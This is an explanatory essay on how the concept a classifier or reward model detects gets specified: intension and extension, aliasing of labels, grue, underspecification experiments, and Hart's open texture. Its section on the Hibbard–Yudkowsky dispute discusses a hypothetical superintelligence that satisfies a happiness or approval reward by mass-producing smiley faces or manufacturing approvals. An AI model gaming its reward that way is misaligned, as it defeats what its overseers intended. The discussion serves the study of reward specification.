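# Specifying What a Classifier or Reward Model Is Meant to Detect

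## What does it mean to specify a target concept?

A classifier is a program that takes a case, such as an email or a photograph, and assigns it to a category. Spam filters are classifiers, as are the systems online platforms use to look for abusive posts. Engineers usually build a modern classifier from training data, a large set of example cases, rather than writing its sorting rule by hand. They give each case a label, the answer they want for it ("spam" or "not spam"). A training procedure then adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs agree with most of the labels. The engineers can then run the classifier on new, unlabelled cases.

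A reward model gives a score instead of a category. Engineers build reward models mostly to grade a language model's answers, and then use the grades to train it to give higher-scoring answers. The reward model's own training data usually consist of human judgements about which of two answers is better, and a formula turns those comparisons into a single scale.

People who build a classifier or reward model want it to detect or score something they cared about before the model existed, such as harassment, deception or a good answer. This is the target concept. To specify it is to settle its application conditions, which determine whether the concept applies to a case, including cases nobody has seen yet. The unseen cases make this difficult. Anyone can check a list of verdicts on known messages, but a platform needs a classifier because it doesn't already have a verdict on every message.

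### Extension and intension

Philosophers of language distinguish a concept's extension from its intension. The extension of harassment is the set of all actual acts of harassment. Its intension is the rule that determines what counts as harassment in any possible situation. The distinction is much older than these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* finds it in the Port-Royal Logic, a seventeenth-century French textbook, and in John Stuart Mill and Gottlob Frege, each with a different pair of names, before the philosopher Rudolf Carnap settled on "intension" and "extension".

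Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, described the intension of a word as the general condition an object must fulfil for the word to denote it. To find out whether a word denotes an object, you have to know the condition and examine the object. The intension and the facts together determine the extension, which is the set of objects the word denotes. The extension does not determine the intension, because many different conditions can pick out the same set.

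The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let W be the set of possible situations and D the set of things that might come up in them. The intension of a concept c is then a function

f_c : W → 2^D

where 2^D stands for the set of all subsets of D. Put in a situation w, and the function returns f_c(w), the set of things to which c applies in w. The extension of c is the value that the function returns for the actual situation. Jarrar (2022), in *The Arabic Ontology*, adapts this definition from the computer scientist Nicola Guarino for a database of the concepts behind Arabic words, and treats two concepts as the same if they have the same instances in every situation.

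A stock example, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) already called timeworn, compares "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". Suppose that exactly the same creatures have hearts as have kidneys. The two concepts then have the same extension in the actual situation w₀, so f_heart(w₀) = f_kidney(w₀). They still differ in intension, because we can describe a situation w₁ in which some animal has a heart but cleans its blood with some organ other than a kidney, and the two functions return different sets for w₁.

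Possible situations matter to anyone who builds a detector, because some of them may arise when the detector is used. Suppose a scanner is meant to detect kidneys but responds to heartbeats instead. It will pass every test on a sample of healthy animals. If a hospital then installs it in a dialysis ward, it will give the wrong answer for the few patients who have no kidneys. The stock example supposes that every creature with a heart also has a kidney. Strictly, that is false in our own world, and the sample just didn't include the exceptions.

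Carnap wanted to show, against W. V. Quine, that a claim about which intension a person attaches to a word is an empirical hypothesis that can turn out right or wrong. He imagined a linguist who studies the German of one speaker, Karl, and wants to know whether Karl's word "Pferd" means "horse" or "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns to point at, Karl's answers about real animals will be the same on either hypothesis. So the linguist describes a unicorn, or shows a picture of one, and asks whether Karl would call it a "Pferd". Likewise, anyone who wants to know a concept's application conditions has to ask about described cases as well as collected ones.

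The same method also reveals gaps in a speaker's concept. When asked which animals now alive count as "Mensch", a human being, Karl almost never hesitates. He often hesitates over creatures halfway between human and dog, or human and hawk, because he has never had a reason to decide whether the word applies to them. Carnap called this intensional vagueness and concluded, rather severely, that Karl does not completely understand his own word. People who commission a harassment classifier are in much the same position, but they will meet their undecided cases as soon as the system goes live, whereas Karl will probably never meet his.

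One known limitation of the function is that two conditions count as a single intension if they hold of the same things in every possible situation, even where they seem to be different thoughts. In ordinary plane geometry, "triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" are such a pair. Philosophers call a concept hyperintensional if it distinguishes contents that are equivalent in this way (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hyperintensionality*, 2021). This limitation matters little for a classifier, because the two conditions apply to the same things in every case, though one may be much easier for a person to check.

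### Pointing and stating

People convey concepts to one another by pointing and by describing. An ostensive definition points to some examples and relies on the learner to generalise. A written specification, such as a moderation policy or guidelines for labellers, states the conditions under which the concept applies. Either method can leave the learner with the wrong concept, as Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates in *Extensions and Intensions* with the word "tiger". Someone who points at one tiger and says the word may leave the listener thinking of yellow things, or of dangerous animals in general. The listener may picture giant hornets if the speaker only describes a dangerous striped animal in yellow and black. Yudkowsky advises using both methods together, but adds that even then the speaker conveys only instructions for building the concept.

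The essay uses "extensional definition" to mean defining a concept by pointing to examples, and other writers have followed it. Strictly speaking, an extensional definition lists every member of a set. This is possible for the countries of the European Union but not for harassment. "Ostensive definition" is the better term when the examples are only a sample.

Labelled training data defines a concept ostensively, by pointing to a large number of examples. It also includes examples of what the concept excludes, much as Yudkowsky's strict teacher of "red" would point to the sky and say "no". But the learner is a training procedure, which may not generalise as a person would.

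### A harassment classifier in four layers

For a classifier, "the concept of harassment" can mean the concept people have in mind, the text that states it, the examples annotators have labelled, or the function the trained model computes. These four can easily differ, for example when a platform wants to detect harassment in private messages.

The team starts with an idea. Its members agree about the plain cases but, like Karl, have never considered many others, such as whether a journalist harasses a minister by sending him a tenth hostile question. If one member thinks so and another does not, their ideas differ before anyone has written anything down, and the later work has no single concept to match.

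Then somebody writes the idea down, for example as "A message is harassment if it insults or threatens the person who receives it." Annotators use this definition to label a large sample of messages, and engineers train a model on the labels. The table shows how four invented messages fare at each stage, assuming that the team agrees about all four and that the trained model relies heavily on rude words.

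| Message | Concept in mind | Written text | Label | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy birthday, you absolute idiot", between old friends | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The thirtieth "please write back", after a request to stop | yes | no | no | no |
| "I know which school your daughter goes to", from a stranger | yes | yes | no | no |
| "He called me a stupid cow, so I blocked him", to a sister | no | no | none | yes |

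The text causes the errors on the birthday greeting and the thirtieth plea. It is too broad for the greeting and too narrow for the plea, and annotators who follow it faithfully copy both errors into the labels. The remark about the school is a threat under both the team's understanding and the text, but the annotator saw it on its own, without knowing that it came from a stranger, and took it for small talk. The error on the message to the sister arises in training. Nobody labelled a similar message, and rude words accompanied harassment in most of the examples, so the model flags it. Rude words are a cue here, which means a feature that accompanies the target concept in the training data but is not part of its application conditions.

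The model's outputs match the annotators' labels on every message they labelled, but differ from the team's judgments on all four. An engineer who measures accuracy on these labels will report a perfect score. Psychologists would say that this score leaves open the question of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. Labels are the easiest standard to test against because they are already in a form that can be counted, but a team that tests only against them will miss the faults that came from the text.

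Not every project has all four layers. Some teams skip the text and ask annotators to use the word as they understand it. Others have a language model judge each message using the text, without collecting labelled examples of their own. Dropping a layer removes one place where a mismatch can arise, but it also removes something to check the other layers against. Reward models have the same structure. The team has some idea of a good answer, writes a guide for raters, collects their comparisons of pairs of answers, and trains a model whose score may depend on something else, such as length.

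### What makes an output an error

The model seems to make an obvious mistake when it flags the message to the sister. But the computation ran exactly as the weights determine, so by what standard is the flag a mistake?

One answer is that a model's concept is its computation. Arbital's *Intension vs. extension*, an entry in an online reference work, uses the example of a neural network that separates cat photos from other photos. It defines the intension as the network itself, including its weights and propagation rules. The extension is everything the network accepts, which will exclude some pictures that people call cat photos and include many that they don't.

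Carnap came close to this position in 1955. He imagined a robot that receives a predicate and an object, or a description of the object, and either answers yes or no or abstains. An investigator who has the robot's blueprint can calculate, without questioning it, which kinds of object would get a yes. Carnap took the result to be the predicate's intension for the robot. He thought this method was more powerful than questioning because, under favourable circumstances, it could give a complete answer.

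This view is attractive because someone who knows the weights and the input can work out the output without knowing what the engineers hoped for. Two copies of the same file behave alike whatever their owners call them. But the view also implies that the model can hardly ever be wrong. If "harassment", as an output, just means whatever pushes the score over the threshold, then the message to the sister is harassment in that sense. Carnap did allow that a speaker may misapply a word through a factual error, but a steady response to rude words would be part of the intension, not an error. The team can still complain that the model detects something other than what they wanted, but not that it made a mistake.

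Cappelen and Dever take the other side in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published 2021). They build on externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker's words are about. In the best-known argument for externalism, Putnam describes a distant planet just like Earth, except that the liquid that looks and tastes like water there has a different chemical make-up. Before the rise of chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her double on that planet could be in the same psychological state and still talk about different liquids when they said "water". The psychological state alone therefore does not determine the word's extension.

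A parallel case can be constructed for classifiers. Two companies train models that, by coincidence, have identical weights. One company set out to detect harassment, and the other to predict which messages recipients will report to a moderator. A sender then writes "please write back" to the same recipient for the thirtieth time. Neither model flags the message, and the recipient is too worn out to report it. The harassment model has made an error, while the report model has predicted correctly. Since the weights are the same, they can't explain this difference.

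Cappelen and Dever make the related point that calling an output a misclassification presupposes what the system is detecting. Likewise, a training label can be wrong about the property the coder meant it to mark. If a model reproduces the wrong labels, someone who looks only at the computation has to say that it has acquired a slightly odd concept, while an externalist can say that its output is about harassment and is false. The externalist description fits the way people rely on such systems. A bank that refuses a loan because of a score takes the score to be about creditworthiness, and would not refuse the loan because the applicant satisfies some function that happened to fit old data.

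Cappelen and Dever also consider the more deflationary position that an output has no content and is only evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire. If there is smoke but no fire, the person who ran for the extinguisher is mistaken, not the smoke. On this view, the moderator in our example makes the error by acting on the flag.

Externalists do need to explain which outside facts count. Naming is not enough, since calling a random-number generator a harassment detector does not make it one. Training on labelled harassment is a better candidate, but labels, text and intention can conflict, as the table shows. Cappelen and Dever (2024) later concede that theories of content made for humans suit AI systems badly in some respects, and that one of their responses had been to build more abstract versions of those theories.

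The dispute matters less to people building a detector than one might expect, because on either view they need to know the conditions under which their own concept applies. If the model's concept is its computation, they need those conditions to say how the two concepts differ. If outside facts fix what the output is about, they need them to tell true outputs from false ones. Nobody can find these conditions by inspecting the weights. Externalist language is more convenient because it allows an output to be called an error, but whoever calls it one has to name the standard. Flagging the birthday greeting is correct by the written text and wrong by what the team had in mind, so an error rate means little until somebody says which standard was used.

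## Can labelled examples fix a concept?

Suppose the harassment team has agreed on a standard and its annotators apply it without a mistake, so every label matches the target concept. The labels still settle much less about unlabelled messages than one might expect, as a little arithmetic shows.

### Counting the concepts that fit the labels

A crude description of a message might record three yes/no attributes: whether it contains a rude word, whether it follows a request to stop, and whether it comes from a stranger. This gives 2^3 = 8 possible inputs. A concept here is any way of dividing these inputs into those it applies to and those it doesn't, so there are 2^8 = 256 concepts. If annotators label five of the inputs, each of the other three could still go either way, so 2^3 = 8 concepts fit all five labels.

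The table compares two of the eight rules. Rule A is "contains a rude word". Rule B is "follows a request to stop, or is rude and comes from a stranger".

| Rude word | After a request to stop | From a stranger | Label | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
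| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | none | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | none | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | none | yes | no |

The rules agree on every input the annotators labelled but disagree on all the others, including the polite plea after a request to stop and the rude birthday greeting between friends. The harassment model in the previous section got both of these wrong. This problem is called aliasing. Two candidate concepts give the same label on every training example, so nobody can tell from the data which one a model has learned.

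Counting the concepts that fit the five labels does not make either answer likelier for an unlabelled input. Four of the eight surviving concepts apply to the birthday greeting, and the same is true for each of the other two unlabelled inputs. In general, n yes/no attributes give N = 2^n inputs and 2^N concepts. Labels on m different inputs leave 2^(N−m) concepts, and exactly half of these apply to any given unlabelled input, however large m is. A single concept remains only when annotators have labelled every input.

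With three yes/no attributes there are only eight possible inputs, and a person could label them all in a minute. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the figures for forty attributes. Forty attributes hold just enough information to store the word "hello", but they allow 2^40 inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. Each concept either includes or excludes each input, so there are 2^(2^40) possible concepts, a number with some 331 billion digits. Each newly labelled input halves the number of concepts that fit the labels, so a million labels reduce the exponent only from 1,099,511,627,776 to 1,099,510,627,776.

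Learning is possible because no learner considers every concept. Suppose a learner considers only rules that fix some attributes and leave the rest open, such as "rude and from a stranger". Each attribute has three settings (yes, no or open), so forty attributes give 3^40 rules, about 12 billion billion. If each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, 64 labels are enough to find the right rule, provided it was among the candidates.

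That proviso matters in the small case above. Three attributes allow 27 rules of this restricted kind, and only one, "contains a rude word" (rule A), fits the five labels. A learner restricted to these rules would choose rule A even if the team wanted rule B, because B contains an "or", which the format cannot express.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one concept rather than another that fits the data equally well. Yudkowsky concludes that learning "is nearly all inductive bias", because the bias excludes far more concepts than the evidence does. This follows if one measures by the number of concepts, but it does not imply that the bias must be bad, and much of the later disagreement is about whether it is.

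### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a similar point without any counting in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is either examined before some future time t and green, or not examined before t and blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second generalisation implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

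One objection to "grue" is that it is contrived, because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that which concept looks simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", and could equally call green contrived. Goodman instead favoured "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it in successful predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". Entrenchment is a fact about speakers that one could not discover by examining emeralds more closely.

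The most natural remedy is to prefer simple concepts. Yudkowsky recommends drawing simple boundaries around clusters of similar things, because otherwise one could gerrymander a boundary around any set of past observations. Goodman's symmetry complicates this, because simplicity has to be measured in some language. Training a neural network reaches some functions easily and others hardly ever, and this order probably won't always match how English speakers would rank the same functions by simplicity. A moderation model might learn "contains a rude word" instead of "harassment", because the rude-word rule is simple for people and networks alike. That is a more serious risk than the model learning to flag harassment until next March and something unrelated afterwards, which nobody needs to worry about.

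### Small black dogs and black rocks

*What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives notation for this problem. Let Ω be the set of possible objects and E, a subset of Ω, the environment of objects we expect to meet. An ostensive definition gives examples S from E, and the learner extends them to a natural category S_E, which contains S and lies within E. If E is the present world and S is the set of dogs somebody has seen, S_E is the set of all existing dogs.

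A "distinction", in the essay's sense, is a function d that returns 1 for members of S_E and 0 for everything else in E. It only has to separate dogs from non-dogs among the objects in E. "Has a heart" is a distinction for "has a kidney", as long as E contains only healthy animals.

Suppose a child grows up in a place where all the dogs are small and black, and nothing else of that size is black. The rule "small and black" is then a perfect distinction for dogs. The child moves to a larger environment E′, which also has white poodles, Saint Bernards and small black rocks. If the child extends the definition, the result is S_E′, the ordinary category of dogs, which includes the poodles and Saint Bernards. If the child extends the distinction, the rocks count as dogs and the poodles and Saint Bernards don't.

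The two can agree about every object in E and still disagree about objects in E′, which the essay explains in an aside. They make the same distinction if it is treated as a function on E, because a function is just its list of outputs. But many procedures can compute those outputs, and "small and black" is one of them. The list doesn't cover objects outside E, so the procedure determines how objects in E′ are classified, and two procedures with identical outputs on E can give opposite outputs on a black rock.

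The essay also uses the story about Plato, who supposedly defined humans as featherless bipeds until Diogenes produced a plucked chicken. Plato then added "with broad flat nails". He didn't consider whether the chicken might be human, which suggests that he already grasped the concept from examples and that his definition was only a way of telling humans apart from other things that worked in Athens.

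According to the essay, neural networks typically err by learning a distinction that works in the training environment and extending that instead of the definition their builders intended. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately creates such a case by keeping only positive restaurant reviews that mention the ambiance and negative ones that don't. In the resulting 4,038 training examples, a review mentions the ambiance exactly when it is positive. The model trained on them came to predict that a review was positive when the word "ambiance" appeared. The researchers had 4,279 counterexamples to test it on, but a team that had collected such data by accident would have had none.

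The weak spot in the formalism is the word "natural". The essay assumes that S has a single natural extension to E′, though it admits in passing that there could be many. The outcome may even depend on the order in which the learner meets the new environments. Someone who had seen only small black dogs, and knew nothing else, would have no reason to prefer "dog" to "small and black". Real children already know about living things, which move by themselves and persist from one day to the next, and they fit the first dog they see into that category. As the essay notes, how far S extends depends on what else the learner knows, and some of that knowledge can come from statements, such as "dogs are animals", rather than from more dogs. So the ostensive definition does well in E′ because it draws on information from outside the examples.

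### The dispute over smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, rewarding them for human happiness and penalising them for unhappiness. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces once it was powerful enough. Its training examples would not have included such an object, so no label would rule out treating one as a smile.

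An early version of the argument used tiny mannequins as its example. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered that intelligence is not a loop that responds to a stimulus. A baby loves its mother because of warmth, milk and smiles, and it connects these simple values to a rich model of her as it learns. Hibbard argued that a truly intelligent machine would similarly learn to connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and enough to eat. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him but had never tempted him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

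Yudkowsky returned to the smiley faces in a 2006 draft book chapter and added a story about tanks. He told the story at length in *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), warning that it might not be true. Army researchers take 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a neural network on half of the photographs, and it classifies the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then finds that it does no better than chance on new photographs. The tank pictures were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. True or not, the story shows why testing on held-out photographs offers little protection, since they contain the same cue as the training photographs.

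Hibbard (2006) raised three objections in the email thread *Two draft papers*. First, he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's, so their failure was not evidence against his proposal. Second, anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than any person, and it would certainly not mistake molecular pictures for people. Third, he had since changed the proposal in a 2004 paper, replacing the fixed recogniser of happiness with one that keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness. The reward for this learning is the agreement of the humans it currently recognises, and a separate process learns how to act.

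Yudkowsky (2006), in the same *Two draft papers* thread, replied that the problem was general to supervised learning and that a galaxy-sized network would have made the same mistake about the tanks. He thought the mistake looked stupid only by comparison with what the programmers had in mind. He also saw no relevant difference between the old proposal and the new one. The young machine could not make microscopic smiley faces, so nobody would correct it for making them, and by the time it could, corrections would come too late.

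Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had to choose between arguing that reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence and arguing that it can produce intelligence but must fail to make it friendly. In Hibbard's view, the tank network was simply unintelligent, while the smiley-face machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to take over the galaxy yet unable to recognise a human being. Hibbard (2006), *Reply to AIRisk*, then argued that Yudkowsky's argument rested on contradictory assumptions, and added that even simple neural networks can learn to distinguish smiley faces from human faces. If Yudkowsky wanted to show a failure, Hibbard said, he should show it for a strong design, in which the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, keeps relearning this as people change, gives unhappiness extra weight, and has no incentive to kill unhappy people or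 to multiply happy ones.

Yudkowsky answered the charge of contradiction by distinguishing between telling two pictures apart and classifying them as somebody intends. The first is trivial, since it only requires comparing pixels. To illustrate the second, he imagined training data with three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats and vehicles as negative ones. New data then include another smile and two molecular smiley faces. One classification groups the smiley faces with the smiles and another leaves them out, and both fit every training label. A machine of any intelligence can distinguish a smiley face from a human face, but whether the difference matters depends on what the people who chose the labels wanted.

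Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own. But he argued that people constantly depend on agreeing with one another about classifications, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to agree with them too if its learning rewarded agreement with humans. There would be borderline cases, and no machine could match every individual, but people clearly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

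The charge of contradiction fails, because the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario may be able to perceive the difference. Hibbard's appeal to consensus is a better argument. A learner that receives human verdicts on an enormous variety of cases has far more evidence than one that has seen three smiles. But "agreement with humans" is now the target concept, and we can again ask whether labelled examples can fix it. In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky suggests that the revised machine would mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes. This worry depends on a machine that can manufacture its own approvals. Continued correction is a sensible plan for an ordinary classifier, whose engineers can label new kinds of case as they turn up.

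The essay also gives a harder example, in which the consensus itself doesn't settle the answer. A learner that has seen labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, however capable, could not infer from them whether to switch off life support for a patient who still breathes but has lost much of her brain. Nobody in ancient Greece was in that condition, so the considerations that bear on it did not affect the labels.

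### What it means that language models get the smiley faces right

Critics of the 2008 essay have since objected that the counting argument is irrelevant because networks do not pick at random from the concepts that fit their data. Networks have inductive biases, and these have proved good enough for them to generalise well in practice. One critic put the smiley-face case to a language model, which gave the answer a person would give. The essay also mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing games, and strong chess programs now use neural networks.

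This evidence has some force. Anyone who expected strange generalisations because the concept space is large would have been surprised by almost every successful classifier of the past fifteen years, and Hibbard's forecast that a capable learner would match the human consensus looks fairly accurate in this case. The chess example counts for less because the rules of chess determine who has won any new game, so engineers can produce as many correctly labelled games as they like, which nobody can do for smiles or harassment.

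Two things limit what the smiley-face answer proves. First, the language model learned its concept of a smile from a huge body of human writing, very likely including this dispute, rather than from a few labelled photographs. This supports the claim that labels need help from other information and shows that such help is now available, but it doesn't show that a small set of labels suffices. Second, Yudkowsky's defenders point out that a system trained to give answers people approve of would give the approved answer to this question in any case. Even if a model answers correctly about smiles in words, a detector built from it with labelled pictures may rely on some other cue. So the old example no longer shows that machines can't learn the human concept, but finding out whether a particular detector has learned it still requires testing.

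### Same data, different models

If a learner's biases were strong enough to select one concept, training it several times on the same data should produce models that agree about new cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) tested this. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. A later summary, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements people have in mind and those the procedure enforces.

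With underspecification, the right and wrong solutions score the same, and some arbitrary detail of training determines which one the model learns. In other cases, the training data favour the wrong cue. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous, and a model trained on such photographs improves its score by using the ink. Every copy of the model will then tend to share the fault.

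D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the point with a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D the average number of days they remain infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. Without intervention, about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak with the first pair, but less than 5% with the second.

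In their main image experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a much larger model, BiT, varying the seed and the way they initialised the new weights. They then compared the models' accuracy on ordinary test images with their accuracy on distorted images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

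| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ImageNet) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The fifty copies of ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but on pixelated ones the spread in their accuracy is more than twenty times as large. On average, two copies give different answers on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of those in ObjectNet, though some of that disagreement is to be expected with so many possible wrong answers. The researchers stress the variation between copies, but the averages matter too. Pixelation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, far more than the copies differ from one another. Most of the failure was common to all fifty, which suggests that they shared an unsuitable bias.

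Their language experiment is closer to the problem of cues. The researchers trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All the resulting models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between this preference and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. How strongly a model relied on gender depended on the random seed, and the difference could not be seen from the correlations with human scores.

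These models are old and small by current standards, but the question remains open for newer ones. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the same problem in fine-tuned large language models, and illustrates it with two runs that both reach 60% accuracy while only 20% of their predictions overlap. It also cites an earlier review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed and so could not have detected this variation. In *DIVERSE*, Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026) produce such variants deliberately, by adding adjustable layers to a trained image model and searching for settings that preserve its accuracy while changing its predictions.

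Scale may help with part of this. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained language models with different seeds and measured how far their next-word probabilities diverged. Larger models converged again late in training, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed less on rare words and content words than on common words and function words such as "the". This weakens the case for scale, since words like "harassment" are content words. Agreement between runs also shows only that a bias is stable, since fifty models that all respond to rude words would agree perfectly.

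When a cue matches the label on every training example, some researchers no longer rely on training alone to find the right concept. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) learns several classifiers that fit the labels but differ on unlabelled data from the new environment, then uses extra information to choose among them. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, also assume that the correct generalisation is underspecified in such cases, and propose learning a set of concepts instead of one. In the three-attribute example, this would mean finding rules A and B and asking the team about the birthday greeting. If the team answered "no", that would eliminate A and three other concepts.

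Getting the right concept into the set is difficult. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, a study of how such methods perform outside the training distribution, found that using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that the best choice depended on which unlabelled data were available. Adding more candidate classifiers did not solve the problem. If none of the candidates tracks the target concept, the team can answer every question correctly and still end up with a classifier that tracks a cue.

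## Can a written definition fix a concept?

When examples leave open what a concept applies to, a team can write down the rule it meant so that nobody has to guess. But written definitions can fail too. The best-known case is the definition of a human as a featherless biped, which also fits a plucked chicken.

The story of the plucked chicken comes from Diogenes Laertius in *Vitae philosophorum* (translated by R. D. Hicks, 1925), an ancient collection of philosophers' lives. In Plato's *Statesman* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925), the description of humans as featherless bipeds has a narrower purpose. A visitor wants to define the king, whom he treats as the herdsman of human beings, so he has to separate the human herd from the others. He divides walking animals into two-legged and four-legged, remarks that the two-legged class contains only humans and feathered creatures, and divides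 that class by feathers. The division works for this purpose because plucked chickens are not among the herds he needs to tell apart. But it distinguishes humans by something they lack, so any other two-legged animal that loses its feathers also falls into their class. *Herds of Featherless Bipeds*, a study of the dialogue, finds this kind of division prominent there.

In the anecdote, the Athenians had already judged that the chicken was not human and changed the definition to fit, so their judgement determined what counted as human. The definition was still faulty after they added the clause about broad nails, since a man who has lost a leg is human but not a biped.

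A definition sometimes overrides people's intuitions about what belongs in a category. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho mention in *Categorization and Concepts*, a survey of the psychology of concepts, that people credit whales and dolphins with many of the features of fish but still class them as mammals. Here most people let a zoologist's criterion overrule the resemblance. A platform has to decide whether the written text of its harassment policy or its moderators' judgement has authority. If the text does, the rude birthday greeting is harassment until somebody amends the text. Otherwise, the text is only the moderators' best summary so far of what counts as harassment.

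### Games, birds and triangles

What psychologists call "the classical view" is that all instances of a concept share properties that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for membership. The most familiar argument against definitions rests on the assumption that a definition has to state such properties. Since most everyday concepts have none, the argument goes, no definition can fix those concepts.

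Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as an example of a concept that is hard to define. Fun can't be the criterion, because professional baseball is work for the players, and competition leaves out throwing a Frisbee. A definition also has to exclude wars and debates. Wittgenstein suggested that games resemble one another in various ways, as family members do, without any one feature common to them all. Even "bachelor", the textbook case of a definable word, needs more than "unmarried man" to exclude the Pope.

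Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested the suggestion in 1975. They asked people to list the properties of members of a category, then counted how many of each member's properties other members shared. The count predicted fairly well how typical of the category people would rate each member. Robins and eagles are both birds, but people reliably give them different ratings. Goldstone and colleagues also report that people think of typical members sooner when listing a category, and are quicker to confirm that those members belong to it. If having a concept meant applying a rule, one might expect everything that satisfied the rule to be an equally good example.

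Some members of a category seem more typical than others, but this is only weak evidence that the concept lacks an exact definition. People treat some triangles as better examples than others, even though geometry defines "triangle" exactly, because how good an example something is and whether it belongs to the category are separate matters.

A written definition can also capture family resemblance. A category structure that psychologists have used in at least 30 studies describes each object by four yes/no features, with 1 for yes. The members are 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and the non-members are 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. No feature belongs to every member. Yet "at least three of the four features" classifies eight of the nine objects correctly, and adding "or exactly the first and third" covers the ninth. Together, the two clauses form a necessary and sufficient condition, although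 a clumsy one. Robert Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri modelled human learners in much the same way, as forming a simple rule and remembering the odd exception. So the argument from family resemblance succeeds against definitions that require the same features of every member, but a specification can include as many clauses as its writers are willing to add.

Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people the same questions about category membership on different occasions and found that they often contradicted their earlier answers. No definition can reproduce judgements that change from one week to the next. Labels collected from those people would be just as inconsistent, so this finding is no reason to prefer labelled examples to a definition.

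### Vehicles in the park

A list of exceptions covers only the exceptions that somebody has met. Friedrich Waismann argued in "Verifiability" (1945) that definitions of nearly all words for things in the world have this limitation. Suppose the cat next door grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The ordinary use of "cat" doesn't settle whether it is still a cat, because the people who shaped that use never considered such an animal. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. A vague word like "heap" already has doubtful cases, which a stricter rule can settle, whereas an open-textured word may have none now but acquire some later, and no rule can prevent that in advance.

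The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about statutes in 1958. A rule that forbids vehicles in a public park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart said the word "vehicle" has a core of settled cases and a penumbra of cases that an official has to decide. Lon Fuller replied the same year with the example of a military truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule may not have been meant to exclude it. A better definition of "vehicle" would not remove this doubt, because the doubt is about the rule's purpose.

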